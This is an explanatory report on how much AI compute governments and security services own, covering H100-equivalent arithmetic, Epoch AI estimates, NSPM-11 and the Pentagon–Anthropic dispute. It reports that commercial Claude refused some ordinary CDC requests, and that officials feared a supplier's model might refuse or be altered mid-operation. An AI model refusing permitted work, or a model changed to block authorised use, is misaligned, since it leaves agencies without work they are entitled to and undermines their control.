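# AI compute owned by governments, militaries and security services

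## What counts as government-owned AI compute

AI compute is the capacity of chips built to train or run AI models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, most of it belongs to the hyperscalers, which are very large cloud and internet companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle). Governments own some through national laboratories, armed forces, intelligence agencies and state-controlled companies. The amount they own affects how much of a country's AI capacity its security services can use without asking a company. "Security services" covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the internal security police.

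No government publishes how much AI compute it owns. Estimates rely on chip counts, procurement records and guesses about secret machines, and they vary considerably with the definitions used. For example, a supercomputer that belongs to an energy ministry and serves university astronomers is government-owned AI compute, but it may be of little use to an intelligence agency that needs compute at short notice.

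### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips.

Large models need many chips at once. NVIDIA sells a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, linked so fast that they act as a single GPU. Many racks working together make a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses that word for any amount of compute that works as one system, even if its parts are far apart. Operators usually put a cluster in one large data centre, because communication over long distances reduces efficiency. The data centre supplies power and cooling, and Epoch AI estimates that a facility draws roughly twice the power of the chips inside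 it. An H100, the NVIDIA chip usually used for comparison, draws up to 700 watts, so a facility with 10,000 of them needs about 14 megawatts.

Ownership of compute means something fairly definite because the hardware is so bulky. Sastry and colleagues point out that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects that an outsider can count and a holder can withhold.

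### Location, ownership, operation and command

Where a machine is, who owns it, who operates it, and who decides what it runs are separate questions that are easy to confuse and often have four different answers.

Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, houses supercomputers and belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE). It is a national laboratory, a research site that the government owns and, in the United States, usually hires a contractor to run. Argonne's contractor is UChicago Argonne, LLC. According to the laboratory's *ALCF Computing Resources* (2024), any researcher in the world with a large enough problem can apply to use the machines, and peer-reviewed competitions decide who gets time. The US military would have to apply under the same rules or get the DOE to change them.

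Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has two machines on order, Mission for national security work and Vision for open science (Davison, 2026, *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science*). Both have the same site, owner and contractor, so a list sorted by owner would group them together without showing their difference in purpose, which matters most here.

A machine's location on a government site also doesn't show that the government owns it. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* places two planned AI machines, Solstice and Equinox, on the laboratory's campus. But when NVIDIA (2025) announced them with Oracle and the DOE, it described Solstice as a public-private partnership with industry investment and industry uses, and did not name a legal owner for the chips. Under the same partnership, Oracle agreed to give the DOE immediate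 access to Oracle's own AI computing, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Government scientists can use those chips, but Oracle still owns them.

State-owned compute is AI compute that legally belongs to a government body or a company that a government controls. Security-service command means that a security service can decide what a machine runs without needing consent from an outside owner or operator.

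The word "operator" in the second definition is hard to apply because contractors run many government machines. A reasonable test is whether the contractor could refuse a job. The agency has command if the contractor's staff maintain the machine and run whatever the agency sends, but not if the contractor or a science committee can turn work away. A connection to a classified network (one closed to the public and approved for secret government data) is some evidence of agency command but not proof, since a cloud company can own and run machines on such a network under contract.

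### Who the state owners are

Civilian laboratories, such as Argonne, are the most visible kind of owner. Armed forces also own machines directly, and the US Department of Defense has its own supercomputing centres, including an Army one at Vicksburg, Mississippi. Intelligence agencies own data centres too. The US National Security Agency has a very large one in Utah, but the public doesn't know how many AI chips are in it, if any. The remaining kind of owner is the state-owned company, often a telecoms operator. Vietnam's Viettel is an awkward example because it sells phone contracts to the public but belongs to the defence ministry.

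Some common labels can wrongly suggest state ownership. Epoch AI's figures on who owns the world's AI chips include a category called "China", which groups the chips sold to companies based in mainland China. The Chinese government does not necessarily own these chips, though some of the buyers may be state companies. NVIDIA uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI's reading is that companies own most of the hardware. Counting the full 15% as government-owned would therefore greatly overstate the government share.

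### The share as a fraction

The quantity to estimate is a fraction:

*share under security-service command = state-owned AI compute that security services command ÷ all AI compute in the country*

The denominator covers all AI compute in the country, both secret and publicly known, including machines owned by hyperscalers, smaller cloud firms, universities, laboratories and the army. The numerator covers only state-owned machines where a security service can decide what runs. If a service controls only part of a machine, such as a reserved third of its running time, that part counts.

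Suppose a country has AI chips equivalent to one million H100s, and the state owns the equivalent of 50,000. The army has a 20,000-H100 cluster to itself and a guaranteed half of a 10,000-H100 machine at a national laboratory. The numerator is 20,000 plus 5,000, or 25,000, so the share is 2.5%. It can't exceed the state-owned share, which is 5%, because the numerator includes only compute the state owns.

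The numerator excludes rented capacity, even if a spy agency is the only tenant, because the cloud company can decline to renew or can attach conditions. Epoch AI follows the same rule for companies, crediting rented compute to the cloud provider rather than to the AI laboratory that uses it. The numerator also excludes capacity that a government could seize under emergency law. Counting it would push the share towards 100% in any country with a broad enough statute, so the share would reflect the scope of the law rather than government ownership.

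The denominator, all the AI compute in a country, is also hard to measure because the best public data is organised by owner. Epoch AI doesn't track which country each chip is in. American hyperscalers often build abroad, and Chinese companies can rent from clouds outside China. Totals by the owner's nationality are therefore a stand-in for totals by location. This substitution probably works tolerably for the United States or China but poorly for a small country that hosts foreign data centres.

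Because the stock of chips is growing quickly, the government share also depends on when chips are counted. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its seller books the revenue, which can happen when the chip reaches a server assembler, weeks or months before it is in use. If the total includes chips that aren't running yet but the government count includes only running machines, the government share comes out too low. Counting a government supercomputer from the day it is announced can make the share too high.

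A dataset's coverage is the fraction of existing machines that it records. Low coverage doesn't distort a ratio if it is equally low for the numerator and the denominator, but it rarely will be. If a dataset captures 80% of a country's compute but only 20% of its security services' compute, the security services' uncorrected share will be a quarter of the true share.

### Why advertised speeds mislead

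Adding up the compute of different machines requires a common unit, and the speeds in press releases don't provide one. Supercomputer builders quote speed in flops, or arithmetic operations per second. A teraflop is a trillion flops, a petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has a theoretical peak of 2,746 petaflops, or about 2.7 exaflops. NVIDIA announced a combined 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox. If the two figures were comparable, Solstice and Equinox together would be about 800 times as fast as El Capitan.

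HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warned at the time that the two ratings measure different things. El Capitan's rating is for 64-bit arithmetic, in which each number carries about sixteen significant digits. Physical simulations often need that precision. Neural networks mostly run well on 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which a chip can process far faster.

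Chipmakers can double the figure again by counting sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero if a developer has set half of a network's values to zero in a regular pattern. NVIDIA (2022) says sparsity doubles the speed of the standard operation. Work without this pattern runs at the ordinary, "dense" speed.

The 2,200 exaflops announced for Solstice and Equinox assumes 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. The two systems were to have 110,000 Blackwell chips between them, which works out to 20 petaflops per chip. Wccftech lists a Blackwell chip at 20 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, 10 in 4-bit without it, 10 in 8-bit with sparsity, and 5 in 8-bit without it. NVIDIA lists a top 4-bit speed of 40 petaflops for a module with two Blackwell chips, also 20 per chip, and Tom's Hardware reported the total as a 4-bit figure. In 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the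 same chips reach a quarter of that total, 550 exaflops.

Epoch AI calculates H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of one H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses 16-bit speeds. By this method, one Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, and one of NVIDIA's older A100s is about 0.3.

NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 3,958 teraflops, but according to its datasheet, this figure assumes sparsity and the speed without it is half as much. One H100e is therefore 1,979 teraflops, or just under 2 petaflops. Dividing by the higher figure instead would halve the H100e estimate for every machine.

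A Blackwell chip at 5 petaflops is then worth about 2.5 H100e, and 110,000 of them are worth roughly 278,000 H100e. The total is the same for the original Blackwell and the later Blackwell Ultra, since Wccftech lists the same 8-bit speed for both.

Converting El Capitan's performance to H100e takes one more step because its headline figure, 2,746 petaflops, is for 64-bit arithmetic. AMD rates each of the machine's MI300A chips at 61.3 teraflops in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and 1.96 petaflops in dense 8-bit. Dividing the headline figure by the 64-bit rating gives about 44,800 chips. Each is worth 0.99 H100e based on its 8-bit rating, so the machine comes to about 44,000 H100e.

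| Measure | El Capitan | Solstice and Equinox, as announced in 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline speed | 2.7 exaflops (64-bit) | 2,200 exaflops (4-bit, with sparsity) | 800 |
| 64-bit speed | 2.7 exaflops | 4.4 exaflops, if original Blackwell | 1.6 |
| Dense 8-bit speed | 88 exaflops | 550 exaflops | 6.3 |
| H100e | 44,000 | 278,000 | 6.3 |

The gap of 800 shrinks to about six for AI work, and for traditional simulation it nearly closes.

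The plan for Solstice has since changed. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, an account of a public talk in May 2026, describes a machine with 100,000 chips of the newer Vera Rubin generation and a speed of 5,000 exaflops, or 50 petaflops per chip, again at 4-bit precision. TechSpot puts a Vera Rubin rack's 8-bit speed at a third of its 4-bit speed, which implies nearly 17 petaflops per chip. If that is a dense figure, the new Solstice would come to about 840,000 H100e, roughly triple the AI capacity of the earlier plan, although the headline speed only a little more than doubled.

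H100e is still a crude unit. It counts peak speed and ignores memory, which often limits how fast a large model can answer questions. The MI300A counts for slightly less than an H100, even though it has 128 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and moves data in and out of memory more than 1.5 times as fast. The unit also measures what a machine could do for AI, not how much of its time goes to AI. National laboratories run a lot of conventional simulation on their GPU clusters, so El Capitan's full 44,000 H100e would be available for AI only if it did no other work.

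## The view that companies own nearly all AI compute and the state is a customer

On one view, government ownership of AI compute now matters little. Companies bought most of the chips and decide what runs on them, and a government that needs a lot of AI computing signs a contract for it, as a bank would. The evidence comes mainly from a survey of individual supercomputers and estimates of who bought the world's AI chips. At least one former intelligence official describes the American security agencies the same way.

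### A count of individual machines

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built a public dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones. No comparable public list existed. The Top500, the best-known supercomputer ranking, relies on voluntary submissions from owners, and cloud companies have little reason to interrupt paying work to run its 64-bit test.

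The team searched the web for phrases such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows and used a language model to extract machine names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. They checked the roughly 2,500 resulting candidates by hand and combined them with Top500 entries, company announcements and other lists. After they removed likely duplicates, doubtful entries and machines that were only planned, 470 systems remained for the ownership figures.

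To be listed, a machine had to contain AI chips, be on a single campus, and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time it started up. As the leading machines grew, this threshold rose from below 1,000 H100 equivalents until August 2024 to 2,000 by March 2025. A cluster of 1,500 H100s would therefore have qualified if it started up in mid-2024, but not if it started up the following spring.

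The team classified a machine as private if a company owned it and public if a government body or a university did. It classified machines with owners from both sectors as mixed, along with private projects that got more than 25% of their funding from a government. For example, a company's $1 billion cluster would be mixed if a government grant covered $300 million of it, but private if the grant were $200 million.

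In 2019 companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 60%. By March 2025 the private share was about 80% and the public share about 15%, and the small remainder was mixed. These figures measure each machine by its 16-bit speed. Using each machine's fastest speed in 8-, 16- or 32-bit arithmetic instead raises the 2025 private share to about 85%.

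Public machines also grew, but more slowly. Between 2019 and March 2025, the performance of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, against 1.9 for the leading public ones. Epoch AI uses the same data to measure total installed capacity and gets similar factors, 2.7 and 1.8. At those rates, the ratio of company to public capacity grows by half every year. If the trend had continued from March 2025, the public share would be around 8% by the end of 2026, though a few very large government orders could change that trend.

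In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a Department of Energy machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis with 200,000 NVIDIA chips. The largest known public-sector machine, El Capitan, had 22% of Colossus's performance.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the change to investment, which grew once language models and coding assistants showed that AI could earn revenue. Investors paid for bigger machines, which led to better models, more users and more investment. They estimate that Colossus's hardware cost $7 billion, while El Capitan and Oak Ridge's Frontier, the most expensive government projects, cost about $600 million each. Governments also tend to build only a few research machines, whereas a large technology company may build dozens because it has to serve its users as well as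 train models.

The cost comparison exaggerates the difference in hardware. Colossus cost almost 12 times as much as El Capitan but had only about 4.5 times the capacity. This may be partly because national laboratories get very good prices. The paper cites trade reporting that Oak Ridge paid close to half price for Summit's GPUs. The cost of Colossus is also an estimate, and the team gives such estimates an error range of a factor of three in either direction.

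Pilz and colleagues identify two consequences of the shift. Academic researchers lose access to the largest machines, because most cannot afford to rent more than a few thousand chips even briefly. Governments learn less about AI development, because companies publish less about their research and hardware than public laboratories do. A government may not know how much AI compute exists within its borders, and the paper suggests requiring companies to report it. The paper also notes that public bodies can use private machines through cloud services, so a government that owns a small share of AI compute may still use a large share.

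### What the dataset misses

The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues calculated this by comparing their totals with outside estimates of chip production and company purchases. They had found 830,000 of the perhaps 2.5 to 4.5 million H100 and H200 chips that NVIDIA produced, and fewer than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google used itself and had little reason to advertise. Coverage was just as uneven by owner. The dataset included 43% of the H100s that Meta reported and none of Apple's.

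The dataset is missing so much that a single machine can noticeably change its totals. El Capitan alone accounts for about 5% of the 850,000 H100e in the dataset's American systems.

Leaving secret machines aside, the dataset probably overstates governments' share of AI compute. Public owners announce their supercomputers, often with chip counts, and companies frequently don't, so the true public share is likely to be lower than 15%, by an amount that depends on how completely the dataset covers each group. Pilz and colleagues make the same point, and they consider the shift from public to private ownership robust because it appears throughout the dataset. But their argument depends on governments being open, and an intelligence agency's cluster would not turn up in a web search for "AI supercomputer news". The dataset is therefore very weak evidence about intelligence agencies, though it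 is good evidence about energy ministries and universities.

The public class also includes universities, so a cluster that a private American university bought with donations counts as public even though no government owns it. The 15% therefore covers everything outside the private sector, and governments alone must own less than that share of the known total.

### Working down from chip sales

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each manufacturer has sold, mostly from reported revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. This method doesn't require anyone to announce a supercomputer.

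NVIDIA takes the most work because it has so many customers. The company has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using financial analysts' estimates, which for 2024 gave Microsoft about 21% of the revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. It then checks the split against each company's reported capital spending. Keeping Meta at 11% in 2025, for instance, would have meant that NVIDIA's share of Meta's spending fell during a building boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta to about 13%. It also allows for bulk discounts, which give the hyperscalers 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer.

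Other chips are easier to assign to an owner. Epoch AI assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group. It bases its figures for xAI on estimates of the company's data centres. Its figures for CoreWeave, the largest of the newer AI cloud companies (neoclouds), are based on the chip counts and power capacity that CoreWeave reports to investors.

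Epoch AI's most recent estimate is that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its earlier estimate was about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Google is the largest single owner, with about a quarter of the world's total according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The count leaves out chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, so the hyperscalers' real share may be slightly higher.

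Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Dividing the separate estimates by that total gives approximate shares for everyone:

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of all AI chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14 | 71% |
| of which Google | 5 | 25% |
| Chinese customers, official sales | 1 | just over 5% |
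| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Everyone else, by subtraction | 3.4 | 17% |
| El Capitan, for comparison | 0.04 | 0.2% |

El Capitan had more than a fifth of the capacity of Colossus, the biggest company machine, but a much smaller share of total AI compute, because companies own many machines. Not all the chips sold were running yet. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, and El Capitan accounted for about 0.3% of that.

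Most government machines fall under "everyone else". Epoch AI set out to describe which companies control AI compute, and it has no separate category for governments. It lists the US national laboratories in this group but doesn't say how much they have. The group also includes businesses that buy their own chips, dozens of neoclouds, and the 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025. Neoclouds may well own most of the group's 3.4 million H100e, but that total is easily large enough to include a government cluster that nobody has announced.

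So the 71% is more reliable than anything these estimates imply about governments. It rests on revenue that companies report to investors, and an error of several points would still leave the hyperscalers with a large majority. The government share is an unknown part of what remains after several subtractions, each with its own error. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally and ignores some joint ventures. That matters little for ranking Google against Microsoft, but it could matter for projects funded jointly by a company and a government.

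### Why "sovereign AI" mostly means companies

"Sovereign AI" projects made up 15% of NVIDIA's data centre revenue in 2025. Epoch AI calls the phrase a marketing term without a clear definition, and says that governments generally promote these projects while companies buy the chips. NVIDIA says that the customers behind most of these sales are based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and Epoch AI infers that many of them are local neoclouds.

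Epoch AI's supercomputer database includes a planned one-gigawatt campus in France. France and the United Arab Emirates are to fund it, the cloud company Fluidstack is to build it, and the French AI developer Mistral is expected to use it. The database classes the project as public/private. Someone who read only a headline about French and Emirati investment could think the two governments were buying half a million chips for their own use.

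Pilz and colleagues add that most sovereign projects are small compared with the leading American machines, and that the United States could withhold chips if a project threatened its lead. On their account, even a government that owned its hardware would depend on American companies and the US government for the next generation of chips.

Epoch AI's view that companies "generally" own these projects is plausible but not very well documented, since it publishes no project-by-project list of owners. In much of the world, the categories "company" and "government" also overlap. Read literally, the rule that Pilz and colleagues use for private machines would put Viettel, the Vietnamese defence ministry's telecoms company, in the same class as Meta. Both sources could therefore be missing state-owned compute. The problem is small for the United States, where the big owners are shareholder companies,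 and potentially large for China or the Gulf.

### Why the gap is hard to close

People who hold this view usually think the state's share will keep shrinking, because governments don't spend on the scale companies now do. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a government had to triple its holdings that year to keep the same share. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

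Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. At that rate, the industry would spend the price of El Capitan about every five hours. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, about double the average for 2009 to 2024. Not all of that spending is for AI, but nearly all of the increase has come since the end of 2024.

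A rich government could still decide to match a single large company. Colossus cost about $7 billion, which a major defence budget could cover. A large share of total AI compute looks out of reach, because the government would have to keep pace with all the hyperscalers at once and replace its chips every few years.

### The state as a customer

In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, in which two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assess a new presidential directive on AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, begins by claiming that the national security establishment "runs on AI infrastructure it does not own". In this account, cloud companies supplied the computing power and the leading AI developers supplied the models,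 and the government is a very large customer for something it can't reproduce or easily give up.

Nguyen gives no figures. The sentence is too strong as a description of everything the agencies have, because the Army and the NSA own data centres. It is more convincing as a claim about the leading models and the machines that train and run them.

If Nguyen is right, a security agency's power over AI comes mostly from being a buyer. The directive, NSPM-11, is meant to strengthen that power. It requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or substantially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval, on penalty of losing the contract. Agencies must quickly bring in several competing suppliers, so that no single company can hold up their work, and must drop companies that repeatedly restrict how the government may use their products.

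These terms came out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, and when Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Both sides had power, since Anthropic could refuse and the government could punish the refusal and buy from others. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other half of the piece, asks what the United States gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies. This is a fair question about how often a customer can drop a supplier without harming itself.

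Anthropic's leverage came from its model and the terms attached to it, though, so we can learn little about chips from the dispute. Owning compute removes the cloud company's veto but not the model developer's. An agency with 50,000 H100s of its own would have faced the same two restrictions if it had wanted to run Claude on them. It could have run another model without asking anyone, but that model would have had to be good enough for the job.

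AI developers rent compute too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, some 40 times the capacity of El Capitan, and that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Both are at the front of the field despite renting. On the customer view, there is no obvious reason why a defence ministry with a good contract should do worse, and it would avoid being stuck with ageing chips. The comparison is weaker for secret or wartime work, where an agency may need to be certain that nobody can refuse the job, a guarantee that commercial tenants rarely need.

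Nguyen thinks contracts determine who controls a system in use but not who decides what it may lawfully do. That decision could fall to the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits into law, beginning with the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. Power over AI would then depend much more on statutes and procurement terms than on who owns the chips.

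Even Nguyen sees a need for some government computing. The directive calls for independent testing of the AI that agencies buy, with a dedicated test range, and Nguyen asks Congress to pay for the staff and compute to run it. Testing takes far less computing capacity than training a leading model. But if an agency could test a product only on the supplier's machines, it would depend on the supplier for the test as well as the product.

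## The view that governments should own the machines their security depends on

Some defence officials want the government to own much more than a test range. They think armed forces that rely on AI in battle shouldn't have to run it on somebody else's computers. The Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027 for a programme called AI Arsenal, which it describes as "government-owned AI infrastructure to maximize federal buying power", according to DefenseScoop.

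### What ownership would provide

The main argument for government ownership is control. On a podcast in March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described his worry about relying on a supplier's AI. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes him asking what would happen in the next war if "this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". Owning the hardware would prevent an outage caused by a cloud company, but not a guardrail or refusal built into the model.

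Secrecy is another reason for governments to own their machines. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* interprets "sovereign" in the budget as meaning compute that the government owns and controls outright. The military could then run classified systems without sending data through commercial platforms, which may face foreign legal demands or have weaknesses the Pentagon can't audit. But the Pentagon already trusts companies with secret data. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* lists eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, that agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Secrecy requires isolated machines and vetted staff, and a company can supply both. The secrecy argument is stronger for a country whose only large cloud suppliers are foreign.

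Governments also need enough computing capacity in wartime. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted by Ma, warns that a shortage of computing "could be catastrophic" and points out that Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Middle East at the start of the 2026 war. He argues for more data centres, whoever owns them, and a missile can destroy a government-owned one too. But a government that owns its data centres doesn't compete with other customers when demand surges, and it can choose where to build them and how heavily to protect them.

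One argument for government ownership is that a single large order gets a better price than dozens of small ones. Oak Ridge reportedly got a discount of nearly half on the GPUs for Summit, which suggests that a government can bargain well. But hyperscalers place even larger orders, so a good price on chips doesn't show that owning them costs less than renting.

### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, prohibits disabling or altering a system without federal approval, and even having the capability to do so. This is a demanding standard, because a supplier with a remote off switch has that capability even if it promises never to use it. Yet agencies can meet the standard "through contractual clauses or other means", and it doesn't require the government to own any chips.

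Agencies must drop companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* connects the waivers to the National Security Agency, which was using Anthropic's Mythos model while the administration fought the company in court.

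The memorandum also gave the president's science adviser and budget director 90 days to write a computing roadmap with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies. The roadmap is meant to ensure that every national security agency has "adequate access to advanced computing resources". It should include new high-security AI computing facilities and the test range, if Congress provides the money. That wording doesn't specify who must own the resources, so a data centre that a cloud company built and owned for a single intelligence agency would count as access.

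A classified annex on sensitive national security issues was due by the same 90-day deadline, 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether officials finished the roadmap or the annex. The annex could exist without any public trace, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the roadmap, although it mentions publication for some of the other documents it orders.

On 29 September the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president stressed working with AI companies instead of regulating them. That preference fits with buying from companies, but it does not show whether the order also provides for government compute.

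### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials who worry about dependence usually cite the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, which ran on Anthropic's partners' platforms. By January 2026 Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always included the two limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

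In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. When officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, it gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

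The Pentagon held that a company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept this. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later noted that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

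Anthropic refused. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth issued the designation. In a memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael later said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call for approval in real time whenever it needed an exception.

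Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government under the other law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority did not think the law required a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

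On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September and expected to move the rest by the end of that month.

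### Chips without a model

The reasons the California court quotes from Michael's memorandum concern the model and its developer, not the cloud companies that hosted it, so the government would not have addressed any of them by owning the chips.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic only supplies Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor and, once the model is in place, can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon was therefore already protected from interference by Anthropic while Claude ran on other companies' platforms.

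Anthropic did control the next version. Developers replace a model like Claude completely with a newly trained one, rather than updating it like ordinary software. The appeals court gave this a lot of weight. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, the majority said the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". An agency with its own cluster and a suitable licence could keep running an old Claude for years, but it would still need Anthropic's cooperation to get a better one, and any new version could behave differently. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use, which reduces the risk of an unwelcome change but doesn't give them an alternative if they reject the model.

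Running a model on government-owned machines would also not prevent refusals that come from its training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Better testing or a different model would help with refusals that come from training.

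Other countries also face the risk that a supplier's own government will intervene. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and Constantin reports that Indian developers lost access overnight. A state-owned Indian AI data centre would not have restored those models, but it could have kept a different one running if India already had a copy and the right to use it.

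The case for owning chips therefore depends on having a model to run on them. A government could buy a lasting right to a copy of a commercial model, use a model that its developer has released openly, or train its own. NSPM-11 allows all three, since it directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and lets them develop their own where commercial products don't suit. Training a leading model is by far the most expensive option. Running and adapting an existing one takes much less compute, and doing so on a government cluster could remove the last outside party able to refuse a job. Critics think this would endanger democracy as well as help the army.

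### Whether a contract could do the same job

Michael has also argued for relying on companies. In earlier remarks on George Washington University's national security media site, he said the Pentagon's AI office would focus on closer relationships with the major AI developers. Four of them, including Anthropic, were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in research and infrastructure.

Much depends on how the government words its contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the government would have to put NSPM-11 into practice through individual contracts with each company. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, called the Anthropic dispute a contract issue that "got out of hand". The eight companies that agreed to supply the classified networks accepted "lawful operational use", the kind of term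 Anthropic had rejected, so the Pentagon got the freedom it wanted without buying the companies' chips.

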